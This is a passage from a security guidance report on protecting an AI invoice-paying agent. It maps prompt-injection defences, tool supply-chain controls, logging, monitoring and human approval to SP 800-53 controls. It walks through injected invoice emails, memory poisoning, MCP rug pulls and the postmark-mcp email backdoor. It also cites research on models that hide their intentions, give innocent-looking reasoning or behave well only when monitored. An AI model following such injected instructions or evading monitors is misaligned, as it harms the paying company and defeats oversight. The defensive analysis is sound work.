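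Suppose the company rebuilds its purchasing agent along the lines of CaMeL. The finance manager asks it to pay today's invoices that match a signed contract and to list the rest. One email contains a genuine-looking invoice, a fraudster's account number and an instruction to forward all contracts to an outside address.

1. A planning model receives the manager's request and the tool descriptions, but no email. It writes a short program that fetches each message, extracts the invoice details, looks up the contract, pays if they match and otherwise adds the invoice to a list.
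2. The harness runs this program, fetches the infected email and labels its contents as coming from outside.
3. A reading model, which has no tools, receives the email and a form with four fields: supplier, invoice number, amount and account. The email deceives it completely, and it enters the fraudster's account.
4. The harness puts the outside label on all four values.
5. The program finds a contract that matches the supplier and the amount, and requests the payment.
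6. A payment rule states that account numbers must come from the supplier register. The harness sees the outside label on this one, blocks the payment and adds the invoice to the manager's list.

The instruction to forward the contracts has no effect, because the program contains no step that sends them anywhere. Only the payment rule stops the false account number. Without that rule, the company would have paid the fraudster, even though the email did not determine which actions the program took.

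The rebuilt agent can no longer do several things that the original could:

- It can't follow a reasonable request in an email, such as a supplier's request to split a payment between two invoices, unless the program already provides for it.
- It can't improvise. If the contract search comes back empty, the original might have looked through old email, but the new one can only do what the program specifies.
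- It can't pay into a new account until a person has updated the register.
- It can't look into an unusual dispute by reading one document and deciding from its contents which to open next.

It can still pay routine invoices, which are most of the job. The same design would work much less well for a research assistant, because it has to decide what to do next based on what it has just read.

### Meta's Rule of Two

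Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that doesn't require a new architecture. It recommends that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent be able to do no more than two of these things in one session: process untrustworthy input (A), access sensitive systems or private data (B), and change things or communicate externally (C). An agent that needs all three shouldn't run without supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

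The original purchasing agent has all three, so the company would have to remove one.

| Property removed | Change to the agent | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads email only from approved senders | Automatic handling of new suppliers' invoices |
| B | It has no access to contracts or payments | Nearly the whole job |
| C | A person confirms every payment and external email | Unattended operation |

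Removing B makes no sense here. Accepting email only from approved suppliers doesn't reliably remove A, because a criminal who breaks into a supplier's mailbox can send a malicious email from a trusted address. That leaves removing C, so that the agent only prepares payments and a person approves them. If the company wants unattended payments, it needs a check reliable enough to replace that person, and the payment rule in the CaMeL-style design could be part of that check.

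The rule is coarse because it treats a €10 payment and a €10,000 payment alike, but a manager can apply it in a few minutes without knowing how the model works. Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

### Guarantees and measured rates

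The CaMeL-style agent's design guarantees that no email can make it call a tool outside the program. This holds for any wording, including attacks nobody has invented yet, and for whichever model reads the email. Repeated attempts don't weaken the guarantee, because each one has zero probability of success.

The guarantee holds only if the harness runs the program correctly and never loses a label, the manager's request is genuine, and the company has written the right rules. It doesn't cover anything the rules leave out. For example, if the payment rule checked the account but not the amount, an inflated invoice from a real supplier could go through when the contract sets no fixed price. An assessor can examine each of these conditions much as they would for a conventional program.

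Measuring an agent's failure rate can reveal weaknesses that no designer considered, because the testers attack the agent as it actually runs. But the result applies only to the attacks they tried and the version they tested. As Nasr and colleagues point out, testing can't prove that a defence is robust. For example, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would still get through 300 independent attempts without a failure about 5% of the time.

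The evidence for both approaches is still research-grade. In its January request for information, NIST listed instruction ranking and agent design patterns as novel approaches, separately from established practices such as least privilege, and asked how mature these methods were. Parameterised queries have protected real databases for many years, whereas designs like CaMeL are soundly reasoned but have no comparable public record of use by companies under attack.

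The company can rely on the design to control payments, since the rules for a correct payment are easy to state, and on measured rates to judge risks that no rule captures. One such risk comes from the list of unpaid invoices that the agent gives the manager. If the list includes the reading model's summary of each email, a fraudster's explanation for the new bank account could reach the one person allowed to change it.

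## Third-party tools, models and change control

One outside firm trains and hosts the purchasing agent's model, and others wrote much of the software behind its tools. A change to the model or to that software can alter what the agent does, even if nobody at the company has changed the agent itself.

SP 800-53 covers suppliers in its SR family (supply chain risk management) and SA-9 (external system services). It covers changes in CM-2 (baseline configuration), CM-3 (configuration change control), CM-4 (impact analyses) and SI-7 (software, firmware and information integrity). Most of these controls apply directly to an agent when the company installs the software itself.

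| Measure | SP 800-53 | ISO/IEC 27001, Annex A | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier review | SR-6, SA-9 | 5.19, 5.20, 5.22, 5.23 | Read the latest review of each tool and model supplier |
| Approved list | CM-7(5) | 8.19 | Try to connect an unlisted tool |
| Fixed versions | CM-2, CM-3 | 8.32 | Compare the installed version with the approved one |
| Signatures | CM-14, SI-7 | 5.21 | Alter one file and try to install the package |
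| Bill of materials | CM-8, SR-4 | 5.21 | Pick a component with a known flaw and find every agent that uses it |

A bill of materials lists the components inside a product. A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the publisher is honest. NIST's baselines leave out CM-14 (signed components) and SR-4 (provenance) at every impact level, so the company has to add them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a trusted registry of outside components, and a list of approved tools and versions that the company regularly rechecks.

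### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic developed and later gave to the Linux Foundation. A *server* offers tools, and a *client* in the harness uses them. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification sets out the exchange:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
2. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a definition of the inputs it accepts.
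3. The harness typically puts this list into the model's context, and the model uses it to decide which tool to call.
4. When the model requests a call, the client passes it to the server, which does the work and returns a result for the context.

Text written by outsiders can therefore reach the model through both the tool's description and its results. Anthropic points out that a compromised tool is both a code risk and an injection risk, and that traditional supply chain frameworks miss the injection risk. The national agencies add that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so an exaggerated description can mislead an agent in a way that an exaggerated manual can't affect an accounting program. Supplier review therefore needs reinterpretation. Reviewers have to check the code and also read the descriptions and some sample results for anything a model might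 take as an instruction.

A tool can also carry labels that describe its own risks, such as "read-only". In March, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explained that these labels are only hints, since a dishonest server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. They added that most clients trust a tool simply because it has been installed. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that OX, a security vendor, found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 public MCP servers.

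TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that MCP's specification states that the protocol cannot enforce its principles on consent, privacy and tool safety. The company has to enforce them in its harness and gateway.

### When a pinned version still changes

An MCP server can run on the company's own machine or on someone else's. Anthropic considers local tools safer because the user can fix, or *pin*, a version and inspect it. This is true in principle, but pinning is easy to get wrong.

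Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, describes tests at Corelight, a network security company. Over five weeks, an administrator's workstation ran one fixed release of an MCP server with 15 different sets of packages. The launcher pinned the server's version but downloaded the current versions of its dependencies. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed, including its cryptography library. Corelight also reviewed 35 servers and found that 23 could pull in new code in a similar way when installed as recommended.

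The remedy is a lock file, which lists every package with its hash. Corelight installed five servers from lock files and started them 457 times over two weeks, and the packages never changed. This is small-scale operational evidence that pinning works when it covers dependencies, although nobody was trying to defeat it. Locked packages miss security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already out of date, so somebody has to review and update the lock file regularly.

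### A remote tool before and after approval

Remote tools are common. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) counted 49,562 records in the official MCP registry on 24 October, of which 31,326 had an active remote address that met the study's criteria.

Suppose the finance team wants the purchasing agent to check that new suppliers are real companies. An outside firm offers a remote tool that takes a registration number and returns the supplier's name, status and address. The company approves the tool in four steps.

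1. **Supplier review (SR-6, SA-9).** Security staff find out who runs the service and what data it keeps. The contract requires the firm to announce changes and report breaches, which SR-8 also covers.
2. **Baseline (CM-2).** They read the tool's definition, then save a copy and its hash.
3. **Impact analysis and approval (CM-4, CM-3).** They test the tool in a sandbox with companies they know. They note that the agent will now send registration numbers to an outsider and read text from one, and the agent's owner accepts this.
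4. **Enforcement (CM-7(5), SC-7).** The gateway permits calls to this one tool, and the network allowlist gains one address. The July version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) makes the gateway's job easier by putting the tool's name in a header of each request.

Three months later, a criminal breaks into the firm and alters the tool. Researchers call a harmful change made after approval a *rug pull*. Whether the company catches the change depends on what the criminal alters.

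| Alteration | Control that should catch it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The description asks the agent to include the supplier's latest invoice | SI-7, integrity | The hash no longer matches, so the harness blocks the tool |
| The server offers a second tool for "updating bank details" | CM-7(5), approved list | The gateway blocks calls to it |
| The result has an extra field with a new bank account | SI-10, input validation | The harness rejects the result because its format is wrong |
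| The address field contains an instruction to pay a new account | AC-3, access enforcement | The payment service accepts only registered accounts |
| The tool reports that a fake company is genuine | SA-9, supplier monitoring | Staff notice only if they compare answers with the official register |
| The server secretly keeps everything the agent sends | SA-9, supplier monitoring | The company probably can't tell |

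Under SI-7, the company can hash the code that runs in an installed program, but for a remote tool it can hash only the definition, which is the operator's description of the code. The last four alterations would leave that hash unchanged. The company can limit the damage by sending the tool as little data as possible and by never treating its answer as enough to approve a new supplier.

The harness should fetch the tool definition again at the start of each run and compare it with the saved copy. MCP servers can notify clients when their tools change, but under the July changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), clients have to opt in, and an attacker who controls the server can withhold the notice. The public registry can't replace this comparison. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) checked all 72,606 of its version records in August and found no tool definitions.

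Checking definitions will also raise many false alarms, because honest developers change their tools too. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and later versions of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. The company can review every change to one lookup tool, but an organisation with hundreds of remote tools would need more staff or fewer tools to do the same.

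Nobody seems to know how often to repeat a full security scan. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked the registry's descriptions for 89 days, but notes that the right interval for scanning live tools has not been measured.

### The postmark-mcp backdoor

In September 2025, someone published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. It let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service that had no connection with the package. According to Postmark, the publisher first won users' confidence with 15 clean releases. The next release, 1.0.16, contained a backdoor, which sent a blind copy of each email to an outside server. Koi Security, which discovered the backdoor, found that the publisher had copied Postmark's genuine code and added one line.

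The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, according to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*. This doesn't show how many organisations lost data, since one user can download a package many times. The clean versions were weaker evidence of good faith than their number suggests, because ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September.

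A supplier review could have prevented the attack, because Postmark had never published its MCP server on npm and could have told anyone who asked. Pinning an earlier version would have kept the backdoor out until the next upgrade. Comparing the two versions at that point would have revealed the added line, although users would have had no code to compare if postmark-mcp had been a remote tool. A network allowlist probably wouldn't have helped, because the copied emails appear to have left through the same email service as the genuine ones.

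Similar attacks continued in 2026. In November, Arghire's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported that an attacker had published a malicious extension in the marketplace of Cursor, a coding tool. In December, The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) described fake servers that launched malware before the agent made its first tool call. An approved list and a sandbox could defend against this kind of attack, but a model's resistance to prompt injection would not.

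### Models, prompts and memory

CM-3 lets each organisation decide which types of change to control. Many organisations list code and system settings. For an agent, the list should also include the model version, the standing instructions and the tool definitions, because changing any of them can alter the agent's behaviour even when the code stays the same.

Prompts are the easiest of these to control. The company can keep the standing instructions in the same version control system as its code and require a second person to approve edits. But the reviewer has to judge how each edit will affect what the agent does. Changing "ask about the rest" to "use your judgement about the rest" looks minor but could lead the agent to pay invoices that match no contract.

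A company using a hosted model can request a fixed version instead of whichever is newest, and require notice before the supplier withdraws that version. ISO/IEC 27001 covers such changes under control 5.22. But the company can't hash a model in another firm's data centre, so it has to rely on the supplier's assurance that the version is the same. If it ran an openly available model on its own servers, it could check the files directly.

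Memory is harder because it changes while the agent works. In the earlier example of memory poisoning, an infected email led the purchasing agent to record a false account number as confirmed. Anthropic warns that the relevant defences will have cleared the email long before an agent acts on such a note. It adds that an agent can also save a mistaken guess, without any attacker involved, and later treat it as settled.

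Existing controls miss this for two reasons. Requiring approval under CM-3 for every note would make memory useless. SI-7 looks for unauthorised changes, but the agent is authorised to write notes, so an integrity check would find nothing wrong with a false one. The company can instead approve rules for memory as a whole:

- Each note records which email or document it came from, and when.
- The harness treats a note as no more trustworthy than its source.
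- Notes expire unless a person renews them.
- The payment service never takes an account number from a note.

An assessor can test the last rule by planting a false note and checking that the payment fails. Source records also help with recovery, because staff can use them to find and delete everything the agent learned from the infected email. The national agencies recommend being able to return an agent to a version known to behave well, but restoring only last month's model and instructions would leave the false note in place.

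### AgentRiskBOM

A software bill of materials may show that an agent contains a web browser, but not whether the agent can use it to submit a form without approval. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a bill of materials that records what an agent is allowed to do. It has ten groups of fields, shown here with examples of what the purchasing agent's record might contain.

| Group | Purchasing agent's entry |
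|---|---|
| Identity | Owner, purpose and version |
| Model | Supplier, model version and where it runs |
| Prompts | Hash of the standing instructions and who may edit them |
| Tools | Source, permissions and risk tier of each tool |
| Memory and data | Supplier notes, contracts and how long the agent keeps them |
| Orchestration | Step limit, network access and sandbox |
| Autonomy and authority | Which payments need approval, and how to stop the agent |
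| Other agents | Which sub-agents it can call and what they share |
| Audit | Which calls, approvals and memory changes it logs |
| Provenance | Who produced the record, when, and links to other bills of materials |

Dutta and Moharir filled in records for 13 open-source agents: Aider, AutoGen, AutoGPT, BabyAGI, Cline, CrewAI, Goose, GPT-Researcher, MetaGPT, Open Interpreter, OpenHands, PrivateGPT and SWE-agent. A program then gave each agent a risk score out of 100, based on its autonomy, its most dangerous tool, the sensitivity of its data, its outside exposure, its memory and weaknesses in its governance. The average score was 53.5, and AutoGPT scored highest, at 71.0.

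The scores are more useful for ranking agents than for labelling them. When Dutta and Moharir scored the agents with a second formula, the two rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73. But the two formulas gave an agent the same label, such as "moderate" or "elevated", only 46% of the time.

Fixed rules also assign controls based on the record. For example, an agent with high autonomy and tools in the top two risk tiers gets least privilege, human approval, an emergency stop and tamper-resistant logs. An agent that can communicate externally gets approval before sending and a list of permitted domains. These are recommendations, so a long list doesn't mean an agent is well protected. The company would also have to translate them into its own catalogue.

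The auditability score estimates whether investigators could reconstruct an incident involving an agent. It is based on the agent's logs, how they are retained and protected, how changes to prompts are controlled, and the records kept of tools and provenance. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, the highest of the three types, and agents that retrieve documents to answer questions averaged 21.0, the lowest. These scores are poor, although a company that installs an open-source agent can often add its own logging.

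To test whether the records help with change control, Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to them, such as adding a tool, disabling logging or removing an approval step. Their program found and correctly classified all 33, but each change altered a field that the program compares, so the test was easier than the score suggests. The program would miss the criminal's changes to the company lookup tool unless somebody updated the record, and Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the system depends on accurate declarations. The program is still a good way to notice that a routine update has given an agent more authority, which reviewers could easily overlook when the details are spread across several configuration files.

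### Regression tests as impact analysis

CM-4 requires an organisation to analyse the likely effects of a change before making it. For conventional software, an engineer can often do this by reading the altered code and working out what depends on it, but nobody can read a new model that way. The practical substitute is a behavioural regression test, which runs the old and new versions on the same cases and compares what they do. This fits CM-3(2), an enhancement in the moderate baseline that requires testing changes before finalising them.

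For the purchasing agent, the company could keep 300 past invoices, 40 of which the agent should refuse, and run the old and new versions on each invoice several times because the agent's behaviour varies. It should compare individual decisions as well as totals, because a version that makes fewer mistakes can still be clearly worse. For example, the old version might make six mistakes, all of them unnecessary questions to the manager, while the new version makes four, one of which is a payment to a fraudster.

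A regression test can catch problems only in the behavior it checks. If a company had tested version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp by sending an email and checking that it arrived, the package would have passed. To catch the problem, the test would have needed to check the full list of recipients. Impact analysis should therefore also compare the agent's permissions, and the code where the company has it, before and after the change.

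There is little public evidence on how well regression tests catch harmful changes in deployed agents, but *ProbeID* (2026) offers some for tools. Its method records a tool's answers to a set of calls, repeats the calls later and refuses the tool if the answers differ too much. In a simulated rug pull across 16 tasks, this cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. The method did less well on seven real tools that had changed over 77 days, refusing three and accepting four. Three of the four accepted tools had only one recorded call, so recording more calls might have caught more of the changes.

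A tool's answers can differ even when the tool hasn't changed. In the same study, a tool that reports current conditions gave different answers throughout, as expected, and another seemed to change only because the researchers' own computer had changed. A malicious operator could also recognise the test calls and answer them honestly. This evidence is research-grade and covers only tools, so it doesn't show whether a test would catch a harmful change in a model or a prompt.

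Besides testing the new version on stored cases, the company can run it alongside the old one on live invoices, with the new version's payments switched off. Staff would then investigate every invoice on which the two disagree. This would test the new version on current suppliers and frauds before it could spend any money, but the comparison would not reveal a fraud that both versions missed.

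## Logging and monitoring

Regression tests show how an agent behaves before a change goes live, so a company also needs records of what the agent does afterwards and a way to notice when something goes wrong. Seven controls in SP 800-53 cover most of this.

| Control | What it requires | Verdict | On the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU-2, event logging | Choose which events to log, and review the choice | Applies directly | The company logs every tool call, including those it blocks |
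| AU-3, content of audit records | Record what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and who was involved | Needs reinterpretation | The "source" has to include the text that the agent read |
| AU-6, audit record review | Review the records for unusual activity and report it | Applies directly | Finance staff review the agent's payments every week |
| AU-9, protection of audit information | Prevent unauthorised access, alteration and deletion | Applies directly | The agent's credentials can't open the log store |
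| AU-10, non-repudiation | Keep irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for that person, took an action | Needs reinterpretation | A signed order proves that the agent sent it, but not that the manager wanted it |
| SI-4, system monitoring | Detect attacks and unauthorised use | Needs reinterpretation | The company has to work out what normal behaviour is for an agent |
| CA-7, continuous monitoring | Decide what to measure and how often, then do it | Applies directly | The company chooses its own measures, with few standards to guide it |

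NIST's moderate baseline includes all of these except AU-10, which appears only in the high baseline.

### Records the agent can't alter

The gateway in front of the payment service can record the time, account, amount and result of every call without relying on the model. The agent's own report is only text the model produced, so the agent could be wrong when it tells the manager it has paid 12 invoices. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. For example, the company could compare the agent's list of payments with the bank's every night.

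To satisfy AU-9, the gateway can send each entry to a separate server that accepts new entries and refuses changes to old ones. Each entry can also contain a hash of the one before it, so altering or removing an old entry breaks the chain. Someone could still delete the newest entries without breaking the chain, so the company should regularly save the latest hash somewhere else. Separate storage and cryptographic protection are enhancements (AU-9(2) and AU-9(3)) that NIST selects only for high-impact systems. An assessor can test this setup by trying to delete yesterday's entries with the agent's credentials.

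*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. This is a reason to take these precautions even with an agent that pays invoices. It also recommends sending any network traffic an agent needs through a monitored gateway, which gives the company a second record that the agent doesn't control. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies note that it may also suit organisations that deploy such agents.

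Central review takes more work because a single payment is logged in four places: the mail system, the harness, the gateway and the payment service. The harness can give each run a number and attach it to every call so staff can later join the four logs. Outside tools leave a gap because the company can log only what it sends them and what they return.

Banks and other organisations have used action logs for decades to reconstruct what happened in conventional systems, and the method works the same way whatever the model outputs. This is good operational evidence that a company can accurately record an agent's actions. It is much less certain that anyone will recognise a bad payment in that record.

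### Why a payment happened

Suppose the log contains two entries that look the same. Each records a €4,200 payment to a registered supplier and names the purchasing agent, the finance manager and a permitted action. For one payment, the invoice matched its contract. For the other, the company was disputing the invoice, and the supplier had falsely told the agent by email that the manager had settled the dispute.

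Goli (2026) points out in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* that security teams know what an agent is allowed to do but may be unable to prove what it did. In this example, the company can prove what the agent did but may still not know why.

AU-3 requires a record of an event's source, which for conventional software is usually a program, an account or a network address. For an agent, the record should also include the text that prompted the action. The delegation token already identifies the agent and the person it was working for, but it contains nothing about the supplier's email.

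The harness can list every text that was in the model's context when the model requested the payment, but it can't show which of them prompted the request. Investigators can sometimes find out by replaying the run with real payments switched off, 20 times with the email in the context and 20 times without it. If the agent requests the payment 18 times with the email and once without it, the email almost certainly prompted the original request. A replay requires the full text of everything the agent read and the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn by then.

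Attribution is easier when the harness labels each value with its origin, as in the CaMeL-style version of the purchasing agent, because the log can then record exactly which email supplied an amount. It is harder when several agents work together. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a case in which planning, retrieval and execution agents together approve a wrong payment. Each agent has a narrow role and its own log, so it is hard to tell which one caused the error. The agencies recommend a single log of all messages between agents.

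Non-repudiation (AU-10) raises a related problem. A signature on the payment order can prove that the harness sent it under the manager's authority, but the manager only asked the agent to clear a batch of invoices and can honestly deny having chosen this one. If the company needs proof that a person agreed to a particular payment, that person has to sign an approval that states the payee and the amount.

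### A usable record of one payment

The record below would let an investigator reconstruct the payment of the €4,200 invoice.

| Field | Example entry | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Finance manager, with the request as typed | To compare the payment with what the manager asked for |
| Agent | Purchasing agent, run 8841, harness version 3.8 | To find the other actions in the same run |
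| Model version | The supplier's name for the fixed version | To replay the run, or find other runs on a faulty version |
| Prompt version | Hashes of the standing instructions and tool definitions | To check whether somebody had changed them |
| Inputs and their sources | Supplier's email, contract and one note from memory, each with its origin | To find the text that may have prompted the payment |
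| Call | Pay €4,200 to the supplier's registered account for invoice 118, at 10:42 | To establish exactly what the agent requested |
| Result | Accepted, with the bank's reference number | To trace the money |
| Approval | Allowed by the payment rule, with no person involved | To find out which rule or person let it through |

The national agencies similarly recommend keeping a human-readable record of which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. Dutta and Moharir gave open-source agents low auditability scores, which suggests that many agents would need extra logging to produce such a record.

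The company should keep the same record for calls it blocks. If the gateway rejects three payments to an unknown account before the agent makes a permitted one, the run deserves a closer look, but it would appear normal in a log of only successful payments.

### Log volume and privacy

The easiest way to record an agent's inputs is to save the whole context each time the model runs, but each context repeats nearly everything in the one before. If every turn adds *k* tokens and a run has *n* turns, full copies take up *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, while storing each addition once takes up *kn*. The full copies are therefore (*n* + 1)/2 times as large. This hardly matters for an agent that processes an invoice in five turns, where they are three times as large, but for a coding agent that takes 200 turns they are about 100 times as large.

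Storing each text once and referring to it by its hash avoids repetition without losing any text. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend storage-efficient logging and warn that long, repetitive and loosely structured logs make important information hard to find. A short structured record for each action, with links to the full text, also makes that information easier to find.

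Privacy is harder to deal with. Supplier emails contain names, phone numbers and sometimes much more, and a complete log duplicates all of it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that an organisation can't legally share without consent. Removing names may not be enough, because the times and details of an agent's activity can still identify the person using it. Enhancement AU-3(3) in SP 800-53 limits the personal information in audit records to what a privacy risk assessment has identified.

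The company could keep the structured records for several years and the full texts for a few months, and let fewer people read the full texts. It would then lose some evidence, because a hash can confirm that a copy of an email is genuine but can't restore a deleted one. The risk is greatest for agents with memory, because months later staff may need the email that a false note came from. The company should therefore keep the source of a note for at least as long as the agent can use the note.

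### Anomaly detection

Many security teams look for attackers with software that learns what is normal for an account, such as its working hours, its locations and the files it opens, and raises an alert when the account strays too far from that pattern. SP 800-53 requires organisations to monitor accounts for atypical use in AC-2(12), another enhancement that NIST selects only for high-impact systems.

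This works reasonably well for a clerk who logs in from the same office every morning. It fits agents poorly, for several reasons:

- An agent may work at any hour and make hundreds of calls in a few minutes, so the usual warning signs mean little.
- It may take different steps each time it does the same task, which makes harmless runs look unusual.
- A new model version can change its habits overnight without any attack.
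- A sub-agent that exists for two minutes has no history to compare with.

Monitoring can also miss harm, because a deceived agent can cause it while behaving normally. The payment of the disputed invoice was the right size, went to a known supplier and came from the right account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly warn that when attackers impersonate agents, detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may miss the deception until a confirmed anomaly appears.

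Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when an agent acts often. Suppose the purchasing agent makes 2,000 payments a month, two of them fraudulent, and a detector flags 90% of fraudulent payments and 2% of legitimate ones. It would raise about 42 alerts a month, of which fewer than two would be real. The finance team could check that many, but if the detector ran on every tool call instead, at five calls per payment, the same 2% rate would produce about 200 alerts a month, and staff might soon stop reading them carefully.

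The company will probably do better with rules about the task. It could flag any payment the agent orders without first opening the contract, any invoice the finance team has marked as disputed, and any run with several rejected calls. The agencies accept either rules or behavioural baselines, and recommend using them to pause an agent as well as raise alerts. Pausing matters because an agent can finish its work before anyone reads the alert.

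The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an experienced operator, also considered monitoring during a run necessary after agents went beyond their task in one of its security exercises. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk tests and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work. This doesn't show how often such monitoring catches harmful actions, so a company should test its own monitor, for example by planting a few bad invoices each month and counting how many it flags. NIST, NSA and CISA list validating and securing monitors as a separate practice.

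### What NIST AI 800-4 leaves unresolved

NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues (March 2026), is the fullest official account of the unsolved problems in monitoring AI in use. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops that NIST held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report covers much more than security, including whether a system still works, how people use it and how it affects society. Several of the unsolved problems apply directly to the purchasing agent.

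| Unresolved problem | On the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| No trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools | An assessor has nothing to compare the company's monitoring with |
| Setting a baseline, and deciding how large a deviation should trigger action | The finance team has to guess how many disputed payments in a month are too many |
| Too few reliable answers to check results against | A wrong payment may go unnoticed until an auditor or supplier complains |
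| Detecting gradual changes in performance | The agent may slowly become less careful as suppliers change their invoices |
| Logs scattered across many systems | Staff may be unable to join the company's logs with those of an outside tool |
| Immature identifiers for agents | A supplier may be unable to tell which agent sent a strange request |
| No agreement on who should monitor, or how often | The company, the model's host and the tool operators each see part of a run |
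| Detecting deceptive behaviour | The agent might behave well only when a monitor is likely to catch it |

Workshop participants described comprehensive monitoring as expensive, especially for long tasks and when people have to review the results. Some were also unsure what an organisation should do after detecting an anomaly.

NIST gathered these problems by asking people about gaps and barriers, so the report doesn't show how common or serious each one is. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, and there has been progress on some points since, such as NIST's work on agent identity. The lack of agreed measures still limits what a company can learn from an assessment under CA-7. An assessor can confirm that the company reviews 50 payments a month, as its monitoring plan requires, but has no standard for judging whether 50 is enough.

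### Reading a model's stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text, often called a chain of thought, could fill the gap that action logs leave. If the purchasing agent writes "the email says the manager has settled the dispute, so I should pay", a reviewer can see at once what went wrong. Some people go further and claim that this text reveals what a model intends.

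A model that works through a long problem in writing relies on that writing for its later steps, so the text probably reflects at least part of what determines the answer. The text also appears before the model acts, which gives a monitor time to stop an action such as a payment. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who found "promising early signs" in this kind of monitoring but wanted more work on how to build the monitors. The national agencies recommend monitoring agents' internal reasoning and flagging cases where their actions differ from their stated intentions.

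An agent's reasoning comes from the same model as its actions, and nothing guarantees that it is complete or true. The model might leave out the consideration that mattered most, or give an acceptable-sounding reason for a choice it would have made anyway. The agencies note that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their intentions. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. In addition, some suppliers of hosted models give customers only a summary of the reasoning.

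The two sides disagree mainly about how often bad behaviour shows up in the text. Suppose one run in 100 is bad, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of good runs. The table shows how likely a run is to be bad after the monitor has read its reasoning.

| Share of bad runs that the reasoning reveals | Chance that a flagged run is bad | Chance that an unflagged run is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38% | 0.4% |
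| 20% | 17% | 0.8% |

In both cases a flag is a good reason to investigate. But when the reasoning reveals only a fifth of bad runs, an innocent explanation barely lowers the risk from the original 1%. Innocent reasoning should therefore never be enough to clear a payment.

Recent evidence suggests that monitoring is getting harder. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews and expected the ability to oversee AI systems to erode unless developers and others intervened. AISI then tracked the properties that make models monitorable while testing new models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill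 and colleagues reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

AISI can test leading models before their public release, so its finding deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), monitoring usually means having one AI model review another's actions and reasoning. The finding is about monitoring in general and doesn't show that the monitors companies use today have stopped working. But a monitor that worked on last year's model may catch less on this year's, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes. The company should therefore repeat its test with planted invoices whenever it changes the model.

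Developers might be able to slow the decline. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" to keep agents open to monitoring, for example by releasing slightly less capable models or spending more to run them. A customer can't make that choice for a supplier, but it can ask how the supplier tests monitorability and whether the latest version did worse than the one before.

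The evidence that a model's stated reasoning reveals its intentions is research-grade, while ordinary action logging is supported by evidence from operational use. The company can still save the reasoning, since it often gives investigators a useful lead, but should store it in a separate field marked as model output so that nobody mistakes the agent's explanation of a payment for a record of what happened.

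## Human approval

An approval step has a person check a payment before the money leaves, whereas monitoring may reveal a bad payment only afterwards. A strict version in SP 800-53, AC-3(2) (dual authorisation), blocks chosen actions until two authorised people approve them. Finance departments do something similar when a clerk enters a payment and a manager releases it. NIST's baselines don't include AC-3(2) at any impact level, so an organisation has to add it and decide which actions it covers.

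The locking mechanism works for agents without change. The payment gateway can hold an order until two people approve it, and an assessor can test this by trying to release an order with a single approval. Who counts as an approver needs reinterpretation. If the agent proposes a payment and the manager approves it, only one person has made a decision, so the company hasn't met AC-3(2).

### What approval steps assume

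An approval step works well when the approver has few decisions to make, understands them and has time to refuse. A finance manager who releases ten payments a day can open every invoice, knows most of the suppliers and can leave a doubtful payment until tomorrow.

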